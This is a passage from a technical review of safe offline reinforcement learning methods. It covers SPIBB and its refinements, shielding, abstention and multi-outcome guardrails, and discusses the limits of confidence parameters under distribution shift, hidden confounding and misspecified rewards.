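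Practical thresholds are far lower, and Laroche and colleagues mostly used values of about 5 to 20. In their gridworld, with 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95 and returns of at most 1, a margin of 0.1 at δ = 0.05 would require about 33 million samples per state-action pair. With N = 20, the formula gives a margin of about 128, which places no limit on the loss, so the method's safety in these experiments is an empirical finding.

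That finding is fairly strong, because Laroche and colleagues ran each small-environment experiment 100,000 times and measured both the average and the worst 1 per cent of runs. In the gridworld, ordinary offline learning improved on the baseline on average but sometimes produced disastrous policies, even from large logs, because it relied on actions with only one or two samples. SPIBB with N = 20 was safe and came close to the optimum on large logs. On randomly generated problems with a very good baseline, only the SPIBB methods stayed safe, apart from small losses, in the worst 1 per cent of runs. With a poor baseline and little data, they were too conservative and ordinary learning did better.

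Of the settings tried in the gridworld, high-confidence policy improvement performed best at δ = 0.9, a confidence level of only 10 per cent, and even then it was nearly safe in the worst runs. Like the tuned ensemble coefficients, a δ chosen for good results no longer represents the risk the user accepts.

### Reducing the required count

In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) improve the proof of SPIBB without changing the algorithm. They represent each random transition as a chain of two-way choices. A step to one of four states, for example, becomes a choice between state 1 and the rest, then between state 2 and the remaining states, and so on. This replaces the logarithm in the formula with ln(8S²A²/δ), which grows much more slowly with the number of states. For 100 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, V_max = 1, δ = 0.1 and ζ = 0.1, the required count falls from about 100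 million to 21 million. A second method uses a tighter interval for each two-way choice and reduces the count to about 16 million. Wienhöft and colleagues acknowledge that such counts are still infeasible.

Knowledge about the environment can help more. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) assumes that the user knows which transitions share the same unknown probabilities. For example, a robot may slip with the same probability everywhere on a slippery floor. If 100 state-action pairs share that probability and each has 5 samples, the method can use all 500 samples to estimate it. A separate step, which needs no data, discards actions whose best possible outcome is worse than what another action guarantees.

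In tests with a threshold of 200, pooling improved data efficiency more than 100-fold in a gridworld and in 20-round rock-paper-scissors. Pooling can also spread mistakes, since one bad estimate affects many pairs. Some runs fell below the baseline, and the falls were worse with pooling than without it. Engelen and colleagues point out that all the losses stayed within the permitted ζ, but for rock-paper-scissors ζ was about 41 at δ = 0.05. If each round is worth one point, that is more than the gap between winning and losing every round.

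### Shielding the improved policy

A policy with a higher expected return can still enter dangerous states. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore combine SPIBB with a shield, which is a list of permitted actions for each state. They use the log to compute an interval for every transition probability. For each action, they find the worst-case probability within these intervals of reaching a target state without entering an unsafe one, assuming the best possible later actions. The shield permits the action only if this probability is above 1 − θ. SPIBB then starts from a baseline without the forbidden actions and chooses among the permitted ones.

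The shield has its own failure probability, 0.1 in the experiments, separate from the δ for improvement. It also requires the user to know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. The improvement guarantee is relative to the shielded baseline, which may have a lower return than the original.

In 1,000 repetitions on each of four benchmarks, shielding generally improved both average and worst-case results, especially with small logs. In a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states, the average of the worst 1 per cent of shielded runs was higher than the average of all unshielded runs.

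The formal guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. With 800 possible transitions, seven samples of a state-action pair give each of its transition probabilities a margin of 0.83 in either direction, so these probabilities remain almost unknown. If no action in a state meets the safety requirement, the method permits the actions that come closest, but the theorem excludes this case. The shield also does not account for risks already taken. Suppose an action has a 10 per cent chance of disaster and otherwise returns to the same state, where another action leads safely to the target. With θ = 0.2, the shield permits the risky action every time, and a policy that takes it ten times has a 65 per cent chance of disaster.

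### Abstaining where the evidence is weak

SPIBB uses sample counts to decide where to keep the baseline. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead use disagreement between good policies, for problems with one decision per person and two treatments. Their learner finds the policy with the highest estimated value, then collects others that the data can't clearly distinguish from it. Where any of these disagrees with the first policy, the learner may abstain and leave the decision to the baseline.

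The learner values abstention at the average of the two treatments plus a bonus p, so a larger p leads to more abstention. The method trains a policy for each of five values of p on one part of the data, then tests the policies in turn on the other part. Each test computes a lower bound, at level δ/5, on how much the policy improves on the baseline, and the method returns the first policy whose bound is positive. More abstention reduces the possible gain but also makes the estimate of the improvement less variable, as in the example where two policies treated most patients alike.

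Across more than 2,000 repetitions on simulated data, the method's error rate stayed at or below the intended 0.05. With at least 1,000 people, it improved on the baseline more often than high-confidence policy improvement did. With 500 or fewer, testing the policy with the highest estimated value worked better. The bounds rely on a normal approximation, so the method is semi-safe in the sense described earlier. The simulations used known treatment probabilities.

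### Several outcomes at once

A new policy may improve one outcome and worsen another. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the goal, an outcome the policy should improve, from guardrails, outcomes it must not worsen by more than a stated amount. The paper's main test used a technology company's randomised experiment on text messages. A policy had to keep more users than the baseline without raising message costs by more than 50 per cent.

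There were 2,949 candidate policies and about 13,000 observations for choosing and testing them. Splitting the observations leaves both parts noisy, while testing every policy on all the data requires a severe correction for the number of policies. SNPL uses all the data for both steps but adds random noise to the selection, so that no single observation can change it much. This limits how closely the selection can fit chance patterns. SNPL then tests at most ten selected policies, at a slightly reduced α (its name for δ), and keeps the baseline if none passes. With α = 0.1, the logarithm in the width of the finite-sample bounds falls from about 11.4 for all the policies to about 5.9, so a bound of the same width needs roughly half as much data.

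SNPL found acceptable policies up to four times as often as the alternatives, and its gains were up to 2.5 times as large. It made no errors in 300 simulations per setting, which suggests its bounds are still conservative. Cho and colleagues counted errors only among runs that recommended a change. This measure is stricter than their guarantee, and it is the one that matters for the hospitals in the earlier example.

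### What a curve over δ adds

All these methods normally give a yes-or-no answer at one δ. Reporting the lower bound on the improvement at several values of δ is more informative. In the table, candidate 1 is the policy from the treatment example, now with 2,500 patients, an estimated improvement of 0.020 and a standard error of 0.0098. Candidate 2 changes more patients' treatment and has an estimated improvement of 0.040 with a standard error of 0.025. The bounds use a normal approximation and are not corrected for testing two candidates.

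| δ | Bound for candidate 1 | Bound for candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.003 | −0.018 |
| 0.05 | 0.004 | −0.001 |
| 0.10 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 0.20 | 0.012 | 0.019 |

A hospital making a permanent change might insist on δ = 0.05 and accept only candidate 1. For a short trial that it can stop at any time, it might use δ = 0.2 and prefer candidate 2. Candidate 1's bound is zero at δ ≈ 0.02, but with a margin that tolerates a loss of 0.005, the hospital could accept it at δ ≈ 0.005. If the hospital chooses δ after seeing the table, it needs the wider post-hoc bounds described earlier.

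This curve describes the difference between two specific policies, whereas CCVL's curve describes bounds on Q*. But CCVL can supply the candidate policies, because one trained network gives a policy for each value of δ. The hospital can choose, say, five values and test all five policies on held-out data at 0.05/5 = 0.01 each. δ then only sets how cautious each policy is. The guarantee comes from the test, so it holds even if CCVL's own bounds are badly calibrated.

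### What no δ covers

Every δ in these methods measures the risk of error from an unrepresentative random sample. It does not include the risk that the logged data come from a different problem than the one the new policy will face, and collecting more of the same data does not reduce that risk.

The environment may have changed since the log was collected, for example because a disease has become resistant to a drug. Sawarni and colleagues show that abstention offers some protection when outcomes shift by a limited amount. In their model, a policy that commits to a treatment can lose up to α (here the size of the shift), while a coin toss between the treatments can lose only half as much. Guarding against the worst such shift is equivalent to learning with an abstention bonus of α/2. But the user has to choose α and cannot tell from an old log how large the shift will be.

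Another danger is hidden confounders, which are factors missing from the log that influenced both the logged decisions and their results. Suppose that half of all patients have a mild illness, from which 80 per cent recover, and half have a severe one, from which 40 per cent recover, and that a certain drug has no effect on either rate. Doctors give the drug to 80 per cent of mild cases and 20 per cent of severe ones, but the log does not record severity. In the log, 72 per cent of treated patients recover, compared with 48 per cent of the others. A policy that treats everyone therefore appears to improve on one that treats nobody by 0.24, and with enough data the lower bound approaches 0.24 at every δ, although the true improvement is zero. Random assignment with known probabilities, as in the text-message experiment, prevents this error.

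The reward may also measure the wrong thing. A policy that gets more clicks may annoy customers, just as a language model with a low learned cost may still do harm. A small randomised trial can reveal a changed environment or a hidden confounder because it tests the new policy directly, but it can reveal a bad reward only if someone also measures the outcomes that the reward leaves out.
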